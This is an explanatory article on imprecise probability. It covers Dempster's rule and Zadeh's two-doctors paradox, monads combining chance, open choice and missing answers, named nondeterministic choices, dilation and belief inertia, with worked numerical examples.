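Each event in the table covers two combinations, so a belief function would have to assign the event's lower probability as mass to that pair. These masses add up to 1.20 rather than the required 1, so no belief function fits.

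Suppose a doctor knows that a symptom has probability 0.90 in patients with a disease and 0.70 in patients without it. Engineers who built expert systems often encoded such knowledge as two rules, putting 0.90 on "no disease, or symptom" and 0.70 on "disease, or symptom". The symptom follows only from both rules together, so its belief is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, although its probability is at least 0.70 whether or not the patient has the disease. In another of Pearl's examples, replacing one of two such rules with four more detailed ones cuts the belief from 0.63 to below 0.06. This is a serious weakness because experts often know conditional probabilities better than base rates. A credal set easily represents the doctor's knowledge and gives the symptom a probability between 0.70 and 0.90.

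### Combining two sources

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer gives the example of Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time. Her report therefore puts a mass of 0.90 on "it fell" and 0.10 on the set {it fell, it didn't fall}, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Belief in "it didn't fall" is zero, since nothing she said supports it.

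Dempster's rule combines two mass functions by multiplying the masses of every pair of sets and giving the product to the outcomes the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. With K for the total conflict, the combined mass on a nonempty set A is

m(A) = [1/(1 − K)] × Σ m₁(B)m₂(C),

where the sum covers all pairs B and C whose shared outcomes are exactly A. If an independent witness with the same reliability agrees with Betty, belief that the tree fell rises to 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.99. If that witness says it didn't fall, K is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, because they can't both be reliable. The masses that remain are 0.09 for each story and 0.01 undecided. Dividing by 0.19 gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

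### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh thought this division could produce absurd results. In his best-known example, one doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives the tumour a mass of 1, so combining the two judgements makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

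Ronald Yager's *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987) proposed a different rule, which adds K to the mass of the set of all outcomes instead of rescaling the other masses, so that conflict is treated as ignorance. Another option is *discounting*, which moves part of each source's mass to the set of all outcomes before combining, to allow for the chance that the source is unreliable.

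| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Any of the three | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule without the division | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, each doctor 90% reliable | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

Discounting gives the most useful answer and also explains the paradox. The first doctor gave no mass to concussion, and the second gave none to meningitis. If both are completely reliable, those diagnoses are impossible and only the tumour remains. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities and multiplied in the doctors' figures as likelihoods would reach the same conclusion. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* attributes the paradox to the assumption of full reliability, which real experts rarely meet. Even slight doubt avoids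 the problem. If each doctor is 99% reliable, the tumour gets a mass of only about 0.015.

Defenders of Dempster's rule often say we should check K before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* replies that two sources can conflict even when they are equally reliable, and recommends replacing the rule. Zadeh conjectured from his database model that some evidence can't be combined. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, builds a different model in which the conjecture doesn't affect Dempster's rule.

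Yager's rule avoids the false certainty, but its result can depend on the order in which we combine the sources. Suppose three witnesses are each 90% reliable. The first and third say the tree fell, and the second says it didn't. If we combine the first two and then add the third, the belief that the tree fell is 0.83. If we combine the first and third and then add the second, that belief is 0.10. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in either order.

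*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) uses possibility theory and gives the tumour both a possibility and a necessity of 0.01. This breaks the theory's usual rules, under which a claim with a possibility of 0.01 has a fully possible negation and therefore a necessity of zero.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If Betty and the second witness both heard about the tree from the same neighbour, their agreement doesn't justify raising belief from 0.90 to 0.99. Experts who forecast the risk of human extinction from AI may share sources in the same way.

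Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, suggests a cautious alternative when independence is doubtful. It keeps only the ways the sources might be related that produce the least conflict, then chooses the least specific result among them. For two witnesses who agree, this leaves belief at 0.90.

*A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (Aambø, 2026) studies this property more generally, using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the translations between them. It defines an *epistemic calculus* as a collection of values with an order, a rule for fusing two values, and a neutral value, representing total ignorance, that leaves any value fused with it unchanged. In possibility theory, the values run from 0 to 1, the neutral value is 1, and fusing two values keeps the smaller. Taking the minimum combines two reports about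 one claim, so it doesn't conflict with the maximum rule for "or".

Reading the same book twice shouldn't make us more confident in what it says. Aambø proves that if the values are totally ordered and the neutral value is the highest, taking the minimum is the only way to fuse them that meets this requirement.

The paper also compares two calculi that use pairs of numbers. Bipolar possibility theory gives a claim a degree of rejection and a degree of possibility, with the first no larger than the second. Fusing two pairs keeps the larger rejection and the smaller possibility, so (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9) give (0.5, 0.8). Interval probability gives a claim a range of probabilities and fuses two ranges by keeping their overlap, so 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.9 give 0.5 to 0.8. Aambø proves that the two calculi are equivalent, meaning a one-to-one translation between their values preserves order,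 the results of fusion and the neutral value.

This equivalence covers only the calculation rules. The translation turns a degree of rejection into a lower bound on a probability, which Aambø admits "intuitively seems out of place". Someone who is 0.5 inclined to reject a claim has not said that its probability is at least 0.5. These two rules also don't handle strong conflict. For example, the ranges 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 don't overlap, and the matching pairs would give a rejection of 0.6 and a possibility of 0.3, which the definition doesn't allow. Aambø omits Dempster–Shafer theory because how to fit it into the framework is not yet clear.

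### What a degree of belief measures

Pearl describes Bel(A) as a "probability of provability", the probability that the evidence proves A. He thinks this is usually the wrong thing to calculate. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part of a circuit needs to know the probability that the part is faulty, which may be much higher than the probability that the tests prove it faulty.

In Pearl's main example, Mary has made a ham or turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which. Paul gets $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither result of the toss proves that Paul will win, so belief that he will is zero. But the belief rises to 1/2 if Paul learns what is in the sandwich, whether it is ham or turkey. Pearl argues that if a belief would be 1/2 whichever answer we got, it should be 1/2 already. Otherwise people could raise their hopes just by imagining the answer, and might pay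 for information they don't need.

Shafer replies that sets of probability measures can break this principle too. They can in general, but that doesn't help with the sandwich example. Paul knows that the coin is independent of the filling, and every probability measure that respects this independence gives him exactly a 1/2 chance of winning, but the belief function leaves it out.

Shafer's main reply is that belief measures the strength of particular evidence and was never meant as a bound on a probability. He chose the name "belief function" to prevent that reading. By Pearl's method, evidence that supports a claim to degree p multiplies the odds in its favour by 1/(1 − p). Betty's report has p = 0.90, so it multiplies the odds by 10. If trees fall on 1% of cars in such storms, her report raises the probability to only about 9%, and combining her 0.90 with the 1% by Dempster's rule gives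 the same result. The 0.90 measures the support from her report alone, so it is not a lower limit on the probability that the tree fell.

Pearl takes this agreement as a reason to do without belief functions. Anyone who has a prior can multiply the odds directly, and the extra detail in the masses makes no difference to the answer. Shafer replies that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing prior, and then we can report only the strength of the evidence. This defends belief functions well as a record of evidence, but less well as a guide to action.

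Later writers have mostly looked for a middle position. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) attributes the dispute to different starting points, with Shafer wanting to find the problems that suit each theory and Pearl expecting any rival to probability to prove that it is better. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rebuilds the theory with a betting interpretation and argues that most of Pearl's objections don't apply to the new version, though one about updating still does. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl still wanted extensive studies before anyone relied on the methods.

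Unlike in Betty's report, the masses for the hundred cards come from counting the pack, so belief and plausibility are bounds on the probability of each colour. Shafer accepts that reading in such cases, but warns against using Dempster's rule to combine belief functions of this kind. If two people independently counted the same pack and we combined their identical reports, belief in red would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, even though the pack might contain only 40 red cards.

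## Combining chance, open alternatives and missing answers

Dempster's rule gave a wrong answer for two counts of the same pack because it treats its sources as independent. It is easy to make a similar mistake when building a large model out of smaller ones. A model of a river might have one part for rainfall, which is a matter of chance, another for the decisions of a dam's operator, which are open choices, and another for a gauge that sometimes gives no reading. Each part takes an ordinary input, such as a water level, but the part before it may return something more complicated, such as a credal set. We need a rule for passing that output to the next part, and the result shouldn't depend on how the engineers divided up the model.

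### A recipe for chaining steps

Computer scientists usually take such rules from a *monad*, a way to chain steps that all have the same kind of uncertainty. It specifies what an uncertain answer looks like, how to write an answer that is certain, and how to flatten two layers of uncertainty into one. Below, ⋆ denotes the undefined value, written ⊥ earlier.

| Kind of uncertainty | An uncertain answer | The certain answer x | Flattening two layers |
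|---|---|---|---|
| Open alternatives | a nonempty set | {x} | take the union of the sets |
| Chance | a probability measure | x with probability 1 | multiply along each path, then add |
| Missing answers | an answer or ⋆ | x | ⋆ if either layer is ⋆ |

Suppose one step returns 1 or 2, and the next step either keeps that number or doubles it. If both are open choices, the second step returns {1, 2} from 1 and {2, 4} from 2, so the result is {1, 2, 4}. If fair coins decide instead, the result is 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/4.

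A monad must also obey a grouping law. Joining the first two of three steps and then adding the third must give the same result as joining the last two and then putting the first in front. Without this law, two teams could build the same model from the same parts and get different answers.

### Choosing before or after a toss

Each of these monads works well alone, but chance and open choice are hard to combine. Suppose an opponent picks heads or tails and someone tosses a fair coin. If the opponent picks before the toss, the pick matches the coin with probability 1/2. If the opponent picks after seeing the coin, they can always match it or never match it, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

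In *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism*, Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues (2020) study a short program that tosses a coin, makes an arbitrary choice and reports whether the two match. They prove that the program is equivalent to an arbitrary choice alone, however biased the coin is, and check the proof with the proof assistant Coq. This equivalence is correct if the choice is made by an opponent who sees the result of the toss.

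To chain steps of both kinds, we need to turn a probability measure on sets into a set of probability measures. A *distributive law* is a rule for this conversion that respects both monads. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel showed in 2006 that no such law exists for plain sets and probability measures.

A small example shows the difficulty. A fair coin selects either {a, b} or {c, d}, and someone then picks a member of the selected set. They can plan one pick for each set in four ways, which give four measures:

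- a or c, each with probability 1/2
- a or d, each with probability 1/2
- b or c, each with probability 1/2
- b or d, each with probability 1/2

Suppose that c is another name for a, and d another name for b. The four measures become "certainly a", "certainly b" and, twice, an even chance of a or b. But the coin now selects {a, b} whichever way it lands, so tossing it should make no difference, and the result should include only "certainly a" and "certainly b", not the even chance.

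Convex sets solve this problem. If the open choice between a and b includes every weighted average of the two, it already contains the even chance. These averages have a natural meaning, because whoever makes the choice could toss a coin to decide. *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) uses convex sets for programs whose parts run at once in an unknown order. In one example, whatever controls the order can make a particular result occur with any probability.

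Varacca and Winskel avoid the problem another way, by dropping the rule that a coin flip makes no difference when both sides lead to the same result. Affeldt and colleagues keep the rule because dropping it can cause problems in some applications. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* (2025) notes that the underlying problem, the lack of a distributive law, arises even with two layers of plain open choice. It studies weak distributive laws, which relax the requirements. These can be hard to verify, and *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025) offers an easier method that also covers continuous quantities.

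### The laws of chance and open choice

Let x +p y mean "x with probability p, otherwise y", and let x ⊕ y mean an open choice between x and y. *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases* (Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, 2020) proves that two expressions built from these operations describe the same convex set if and only if a short list of laws makes them equal.

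Order, grouping and repetition make no difference to an open choice, so x ⊕ x = x. Chance obeys similar laws if we adjust the probabilities. For example, x +p y = y +(1−p) x. Similarly, (x +½ y) +½ z equals x +¼ (y +⅓ z), because both give x and y a probability of 1/4 each and z a probability of 1/2.

One law connects the two operations:

x +p (y ⊕ z) = (x +p y) ⊕ (x +p z).

On the left, chance acts first and someone picks y or z only if x doesn't occur, while on the right they pick in advance. The two sides are equal because the pick matters only when x doesn't occur, so waiting for the outcome gives no advantage. With the hundred cards, someone could fix the colours of the 20 uncounted cards before the draw, or wait until one of them is drawn. Either way, the probability of red ranges from 0.40 to 0.60.

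The reverse law would be

x ⊕ (y +p z) = (x ⊕ y) +p (x ⊕ z),

which is false for convex sets. Let x be £50, y be £100 and z be nothing, with p = 1/2. On the left, the choice is between a certain £50 and a fair gamble worth £50 on average, so the expected payoff is exactly £50. On the right, the person choosing sees the toss first. An opponent could leave us with £50 after heads and nothing after tails, for an average of £25, while a helper could raise the average to £75.

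According to Affeldt and colleagues, Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin showed that accepting both laws makes every probability strictly between 0 and 1 give the same result, so a 1% chance of disaster would be no different from a 99% chance. This mistake is easy to make. In 2016, Jeremy Gibbons and two colleagues reported that a set of laws he and Ralf Hinze had published in 2011 was inconsistent, although none of the original results depended on the error. Affeldt and colleagues showed that the corrected laws are consistent by building a model of them in Coq.

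Bonchi and colleagues also prove that any convex set generated by finitely many measures has a unique shortest list of generators, namely its corners. Two teams can therefore check whether their results match by comparing corners.

### Three treatments of a missing answer

Adding ⋆ to these laws raises the question of how it should interact with chance and open choice. In *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination*, Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli compare three theories:

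- The first has no further law. Its results are convex sets of subprobabilities, so they keep track of the undefined mass.
- The second adds the law x ⊕ ⋆ = x, under which an open possibility of getting no answer makes no difference.
- The third adds both this law and x +p ⋆ = ⋆, the *black-hole* law, under which any chance of getting no answer, however small, becomes total failure.

Consider a calculation with two steps. The first looks up a figure and crashes with probability 0.10. If it succeeds, the second uses one of two methods, and we don't know which. Method A always returns the answer a, while method B runs forever. The whole calculation is

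(a ⊕ ⋆) +0.9 ⋆.

With no further law, we can use the law connecting chance and open choice to move the open choice to the outside:

(a ⊕ ⋆) +0.9 ⋆ = (a +0.9 ⋆) ⊕ (⋆ +0.9 ⋆) = (a +0.9 ⋆) ⊕ ⋆.

The probability of getting an answer is therefore between 0 and 0.90, and the undefined mass is between 0.10 and 1. In the second theory, a ⊕ ⋆ equals a, so the calculation reduces to a +0.9 ⋆, which no longer includes method B. In the third theory, the black-hole law then reduces this to ⋆.

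The table gives the probability of getting an answer in this calculation and in two simpler ones.

| Calculation | No further law | x ⊕ ⋆ = x | x ⊕ ⋆ = x and x +p ⋆ = ⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step always works, then method A or B | 0 to 1 | at most 1 | exactly 1 |
| The first step crashes 10% of the time, then method A | exactly 0.90 | at most 0.90 | no answer |
| The first step crashes 10% of the time, then method A or B | 0 to 0.90 | at most 0.90 | no answer |

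The second theory gives only upper limits. Since a equals a ⊕ ⋆, a program that certainly returns a has the same description as one that might return nothing. Any set that contains a subprobability must also contain every smaller one. The theory suits searches such as Floyd's eight-queens program, where failed runs don't count, but not safety guarantees, because it hides method B.

The black-hole law looks absurd for a program that occasionally crashes. It would make a draw from the hundred cards entirely undefined because ten of them are colourless. The law makes more sense if ⋆ means that there are no options to choose from. Combining two branches by chance means picking one option from each, which is impossible if either branch has none. For example, if the judgements about one branch of a model contradict each other, no probability measure fits the model as a whole. But the third theory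 doesn't always give cautious results. In the first row of the table, method B has no effect on the result, which is that an answer is certain.

The black-hole law also makes it impossible to measure how far apart two programs are. Suppose distances run from 0 to 1, and changing what a program does in one run out of 1,000 moves it by at most 0.001. Then x and x +0.999 ⋆ are at most 0.001 apart. But the black-hole law makes the second program equal to ⋆, so x is within 0.001 of ⋆. The same argument works for one run in a million, or any smaller fraction, so the distance from x to ⋆ must be zero. Since x could be any program, all programs are at distance zero from each other.

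The useful law for guarantees is x ⊕ ⋆ = ⋆, which treats an open possibility of failure as failure. *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, 2018) connects these laws to ways of scoring a program. If an answer scores 1 and ⋆ scores 0, a program's largest (angelic) value matches x ⊕ ⋆ = x, its smallest (demonic) value matches x ⊕ ⋆ = ⋆, and keeping both values matches adding no further law. The two-step calculation has an angelic score of 0.90 and a demonic score of 0, so keeping both gives 0 to 0.90.

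If we add no further law, we keep the undefined mass, which is again the safest default. *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* gives translations from the first theory into each of the other two. Translating the parts and then joining them gives the same result as joining them and then translating the whole. A team can therefore wait to decide how to treat missing answers until it knows what the model is for.

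### Rescaling at every step

Another way to handle missing answers is to discard the undefined mass at every step and rescale the rest, so that every intermediate result would be an ordinary probability measure. Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) show in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* that this breaks the grouping law.

The main example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind the left, middle or right door, and a player picks the middle one. The host then opens a door that is neither the player's choice nor the one with the prize. If the prize is behind the middle door, the host opens the left or right door with equal probability. Suppose the host opens the left door, and we treat every run in which he opens the right door as having no answer.

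| Prize | Probability that the host opens the left door | Rescaling once at the end | Rescaling the host's step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Right | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If we rescale only at the end, the weights are first 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for the middle door and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for the right one. Rescaling turns these into 1/3 and 2/3, so the player should switch. If we rescale the host's step first, the 1/2 in the middle row becomes 1. The two doors then have equal weight, and switching makes no difference.

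Both calculations use the same steps in the same order, but group them differently. Di Lavore and colleagues point out that the second solves a different problem, in which we force the host to open the left door, so the choice gives us no information about the prize. They see this flexibility as useful. They also prove that the black-hole rule is the only way to turn subprobabilities into either full measures or ⋆ that satisfies all the requirements of a distributive law. Anyone who wants to divide a model up freely is therefore safer carrying the undefined mass through to the end and rescaling once, if at all.

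### One unknown used twice

Convex sets obey the grouping law, but the order of steps can still matter when it shouldn't. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) gives an example with a fair coin and a switch in an unknown position. If the switch is on, the result is red. If it is off, the result is green after heads and blue after tails. Green and blue are therefore always equally probable, and a bet that wins £1 on green and loses £1 on blue has an expected value of zero.

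We could also describe the same situation by looking at the coin first and then the switch. After heads, the switch decides between red and green, and after tails, it decides between red and blue. But if we calculate with convex sets, each branch gets its own open choice, and the calculation doesn't record that both choices depend on the same switch. It therefore allows the switch to be on after heads and off after tails, which gives red and blue a probability of 1/2 each. The bet's expected value now ranges from −50p to +50p.

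Liell-Cock and Staton want to be able to reorder steps that don't depend on each other, drop steps whose results nobody uses, and move a step shared by both branches to the front. With unnamed choices, these rules lead to trouble. If order also makes no difference within an open choice, we can argue as follows:

1. x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +½ (x ⊕ y), because tossing a coin makes no difference if both sides lead to the same place.
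2. This equals (x ⊕ y) +½ (y ⊕ x), because x ⊕ y and y ⊕ x are the same open choice.
3. This equals (x +½ y) ⊕ (y +½ x), if we can make the choice before the toss instead of after it.
4. Both options are now the same fair gamble, so the result is x +½ y.

The argument turns every open choice into a fair coin toss. This repeats the mistake of calling the 20 uncounted cards half red and half blue, but here the mistake follows from laws that each look harmless. The argument fails at the third step for convex sets and at the first step for Varacca and Winskel's alternative.

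Liell-Cock and Staton instead name each open choice. Two choices refer to the same switch exactly when they have the same name. This blocks the second step, because exchanging x and y also exchanges the meanings of "on" and "off", and the notation has to record the exchange. A program becomes a table that gives an ordinary probability measure for each setting of the switches. To recover a convex set, we collect these measures and include all their weighted averages.

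Suppose someone draws one of the hundred cards, puts it back, shuffles and draws again. If k of the 20 uncounted cards are red, each draw is red with probability (40 + k)/100 and blue with probability (50 − k)/100. Both draws depend on the same k, but if we model "draw a card" as a component that returns a convex set and use it twice, each draw gets its own k and the link between them is lost.

| Event or bet | Both draws use the same k | Each draw has its own k |
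|---|---|---|
| Both cards are red | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| The first is red and the second is blue | 0.18 to 0.2025 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Expected payoff of £100 if the first is red plus £100 if the second is blue | exactly £90 | £70 to £110 |

For the second row, the probability with a shared k is (40 + k)(50 − k)/10,000. It is highest when k is 5 (0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025) and lowest when k is 20 (0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18). If the calculation doesn't use the same k for both draws, it can pair 40 red cards in the first draw with 30 blue cards in the second, although no single pack has both. The first row doesn't change because the same pack is worst for both draws, so testing only that event would not reveal the error.

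Liell-Cock and Staton prove that joining programs with named choices never gives wider bounds than joining the corresponding convex sets. They also prove that discarding the names would break either the rules for rewriting programs or the connection with convex sets. Suppose two programs produce the same convex set but respond differently to some setting of the named choices. Each could be placed in a larger program that tosses a coin and reveals either the smaller program's result or the setting of the choices. The larger programs would then have different convex sets, so the smaller programs can't be treated as equal without breaking the rules or the connection.

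The narrower bounds from a shared name are better only if the choices are really linked. The number of red cards in a pack doesn't depend on the draw, so both draws should share one name. An opponent who sees the coin before choosing can react to it, so the opponent's choice needs a different name in each branch. Gürtler and Kaminski's noDice makes this second assumption, letting each open choice depend on earlier chance outcomes. For a fixed unknown, this gives correct bounds that may be too wide. Using a single name for an opponent who can react may give bounds that are too narrow, so separate names are the cautious choice when a modeller doesn't know which case applies.

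### The cost of names

Tables of settings grow quickly, because a model with n on–off switches needs up to 2ⁿ probability measures. If we named the colour of each of the 20 uncounted cards separately, there would be 2²⁰ settings, or about a million. If we named only k, the number of cards of one colour, there would be 21. Convex sets are often more compact because they store only the corners, but they do not record which choice produced each corner.

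If two teams both use the name "a" for unrelated unknowns, joining their models might also link those unknowns by mistake. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore give each program a label, called a *grade*, that records which choices it uses, and they keep the names separate when one program follows another. A modeller who wants two successive steps to share an unknown can choose its value once and pass it to both.

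So far the method covers only finitely many outcomes and doesn't handle loops that could make an unlimited number of open choices. Liell-Cock and Staton also leave open how to do statistical inference in such a language. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) records further doubts about how to implement names and whether they help in practice.

In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) develop a version for yes-or-no values that represents programs as diagrams of boxes and wires. Ordinary inputs enter from the side and open choices enter from below. Their equations are complete, meaning that they are enough to prove two diagrams equal whenever both describe the same process. They also add an operation for conditioning on observations.

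In return, they give up names for open choices. Each open choice in their language is new, and a program can reuse its result only by storing it in a variable. A choice that appears in both branches of an "if" therefore counts as two choices. Moving it in front of the "if" would turn them into one, so the rule that allows this rewriting no longer holds. In the example with the coin and the switch, reading the switch separately in each branch would always mean two switches, so a modeller who means a single switch has to read it before the program branches.

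## Updating on new evidence

When evidence arrives, a person with one probability measure conditions it on the evidence. With a credal set, the standard procedure is to condition every measure in the set and collect the results.

### Conditioning every measure

Suppose someone draws one of the hundred cards and tells us only that it has a colour. As with the called-off bets, the probability of red is then (40 + k)/90, where k is the number of red cards among the 20 uncounted ones. If they tell us instead that the card isn't blue, 50 + k cards remain possible, and 40 + k of them are red.

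| Red cards among the 20 | Red, given that it has a colour | Red, given that it isn't blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40/90 = 0.444 | 40/50 = 0.800 |
| 10 | 50/90 = 0.556 | 50/60 = 0.833 |
| 20 | 60/90 = 0.667 | 60/70 = 0.857 |

The range for red, initially 0.40 to 0.60, widens slightly after the first message and narrows sharply after the second. As before, we have to condition each measure and then compare the results, because dividing one original bound by another would combine values from different packs.

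Walley called this procedure the generalised Bayes rule and stated it in terms of prices. The lower expectation of a payoff f given an event E is the number x that solves

L(1ᴱ × (f − x)) = 0,

where 1ᴱ is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. This x is the highest price worth paying for f if the seller refunds it whenever E fails to happen.

The rule applies only if E has positive probability under every measure in the set. If E has probability zero under some measures, we can either drop those measures, since the evidence has refuted them, or take the more cautious view that the conditional probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

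### Dilation

Suppose we toss a fair coin X and an independent coin Y, whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone looks at both and tells us only whether they match. The probability of two heads is q/2 and the probability of two tails is (1 − q)/2, so the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever q is. If they match, the probability of heads on X is (q/2)/(1/2) = q. If they differ, it is 1 − q. In both cases, the probability of heads on X was exactly 1/2 before we were told and can now be anything from 0 to 1. This widening of the range whatever we learn is called *dilation*.

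The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a reason to reject imprecise credences. In his example, Jack knows whether some claim is true and Mark has no idea. Jack paints a fair coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and tosses the coin. Mark sees the claim land face up. If his credence in the claim ranged from 0 to 1, his credence in heads now also ranges from 0 to 1, although he knows the coin is fair and seems to have learned nothing about how it fell.

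White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that someone who knows what their credence will rationally be tomorrow should adopt it today. Mark's credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so the principle implies that it should already have that range before the toss, when everyone agrees it should be 1/2.

James Joyce calls dilation "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities". Someone who was 90% sure of the claim should become 90% sure of heads on seeing the claim land face up, and someone who was 10% sure should become 10% sure of heads. Mark's set contains both opinions, so he can't tell whether the evidence favors heads or tails. Joyce adds that the two possible results leave Mark in different states, because the probability measures in his set that make heads likely after one result make it unlikely after the other.

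Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, replies that when credences are exact, Reflection still applies even if the possible messages would lead to different beliefs about other things. Suppose Mark is 30% sure that Amanda came to his party. He knows that a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either message would make him 50% sure that Amanda came, so he should move to 50% now, even though the two messages would leave him with different beliefs about the other guests.

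The dispute is about whether Reflection applies to ranges or only to single measures. Every measure in the set obeys it, because ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½, but the range for heads does not. Topey's argument is strong against anyone who takes that range to be Mark's whole attitude to heads. It is weaker if we represent belief by the whole set of measures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends. That set was not fully precise even at the start, since its probabilities for "X lands heads and the coins match" ranged between 0 and 1/2.

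The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. They showed that it occurs only if the available information leaves open some dependence between the event and the evidence. Here, a match favours heads on X if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below it. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) notes that dilation conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision.

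### Belief inertia

We should be able to learn k from repeated draws, putting the card back each time, but our set of measures doesn't allow this. Each measure gives one value of k probability 1, and no number of draws can change that. After 480 reds in 1,000 draws, the measure with k = 20 still gives the next draw a 0.60 probability of being red, and the measure with k = 0 still gives it 0.40. Adding weighted averages of these measures to the set doesn't help. Updating shifts the averages toward the values of k that best fit the draws, but the two extreme measures stay in the set, so the range remains 0.40 to 0.60.

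The same thing happens with any two rival hypotheses if the set contains every prior. If the evidence is nine times as probable under H₁ as under H₂, a prior x for H₁ becomes 9x/(1 + 8x).

| Prior probability of H₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the evidence | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |

Updating moves nearly every prior a long way, but the posteriors still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Excluding the priors 0 and 1 barely changes this range.

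White and Aron Vallinder use this *belief inertia* to argue against people who adopt credal sets to respect the evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes their view as requiring the set to include every credence function compatible with the evidence. When there is little evidence, the set includes the stubborn priors that prevent learning. Removing them restores learning, but *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* reports critics' objection that this only creates new conflicts with evidentialism, because no evidence counted against the removed priors.

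Walley was not troubled by inertia because he thought that nearly open priors, like Benétreau-Dupin's near-ignorance, could still give reasonable answers. Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that a completely open prior is never a legitimate state of belief. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. These replies show that a person can learn from evidence using credal sets, but only by adding some assumption that makes learning possible.

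### Three remedies and their costs

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* makes that assumption explicit. Like the earlier table of coin tosses, it treats a prior as imaginary observations added to the real ones. It fixes their number, s, but lets any share of them be occurrences of the event. If the event has occurred n times in N trials, the probability that it occurs next time lies between

n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

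| Data | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No events in 10 trials | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| No events in 1,000 trials | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.002 |

The range of probabilities starts at 0 to 1 but still narrows as data arrive, because no prior in the set has more weight than s observations. The evidence doesn't determine s, and the choice of s matters a great deal when data are scarce. With s = 20, the upper bound on the event's probability after 10 trials without an event is 0.67.

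The model also assumes that the trials are all alike, and the width of its interval reflects only the differences between priors. After 480 reds in 1,000 draws, the interval for s = 2 is 0.479 to 0.481, even though sampling error leaves the share of red cards uncertain by about 0.03 either way.

Another remedy is to discard measures that predicted the evidence badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the idea to Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, and says it still needs to be made precise. Suppose we keep only the values of k that made the 1,000 draws at least a tenth as probable as the best value did. The best value is 8, and the values 5 to 11 remain, so the range for red shrinks from 0.40–0.60 to 0.45–0.51.

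The drawback is that the cut-off is arbitrary. Lowering it to a hundredth gives a range of 0.44 to 0.52. A strict cut-off also gives small samples too much influence. For example, someone who kept only the best-fitting measure would conclude from a single red draw that all 20 uncounted cards are red.

*Dempster conditioning* is an alternative for belief functions. Each set of outcomes that has mass keeps only the outcomes compatible with the evidence, and we then rescale the masses. When we learn that the card isn't blue, the 0.20 on {red, blue} moves to {red}, which now has 0.60. The colourless cards keep 0.10. Rescaling gives red a single probability of 0.60/0.70 = 0.857, whereas the generalised Bayes rule gave a range of 0.80 to 0.857. Dempster conditioning amounts to assuming that all the uncounted cards are red, since this makes "not blue" as probable as possible.

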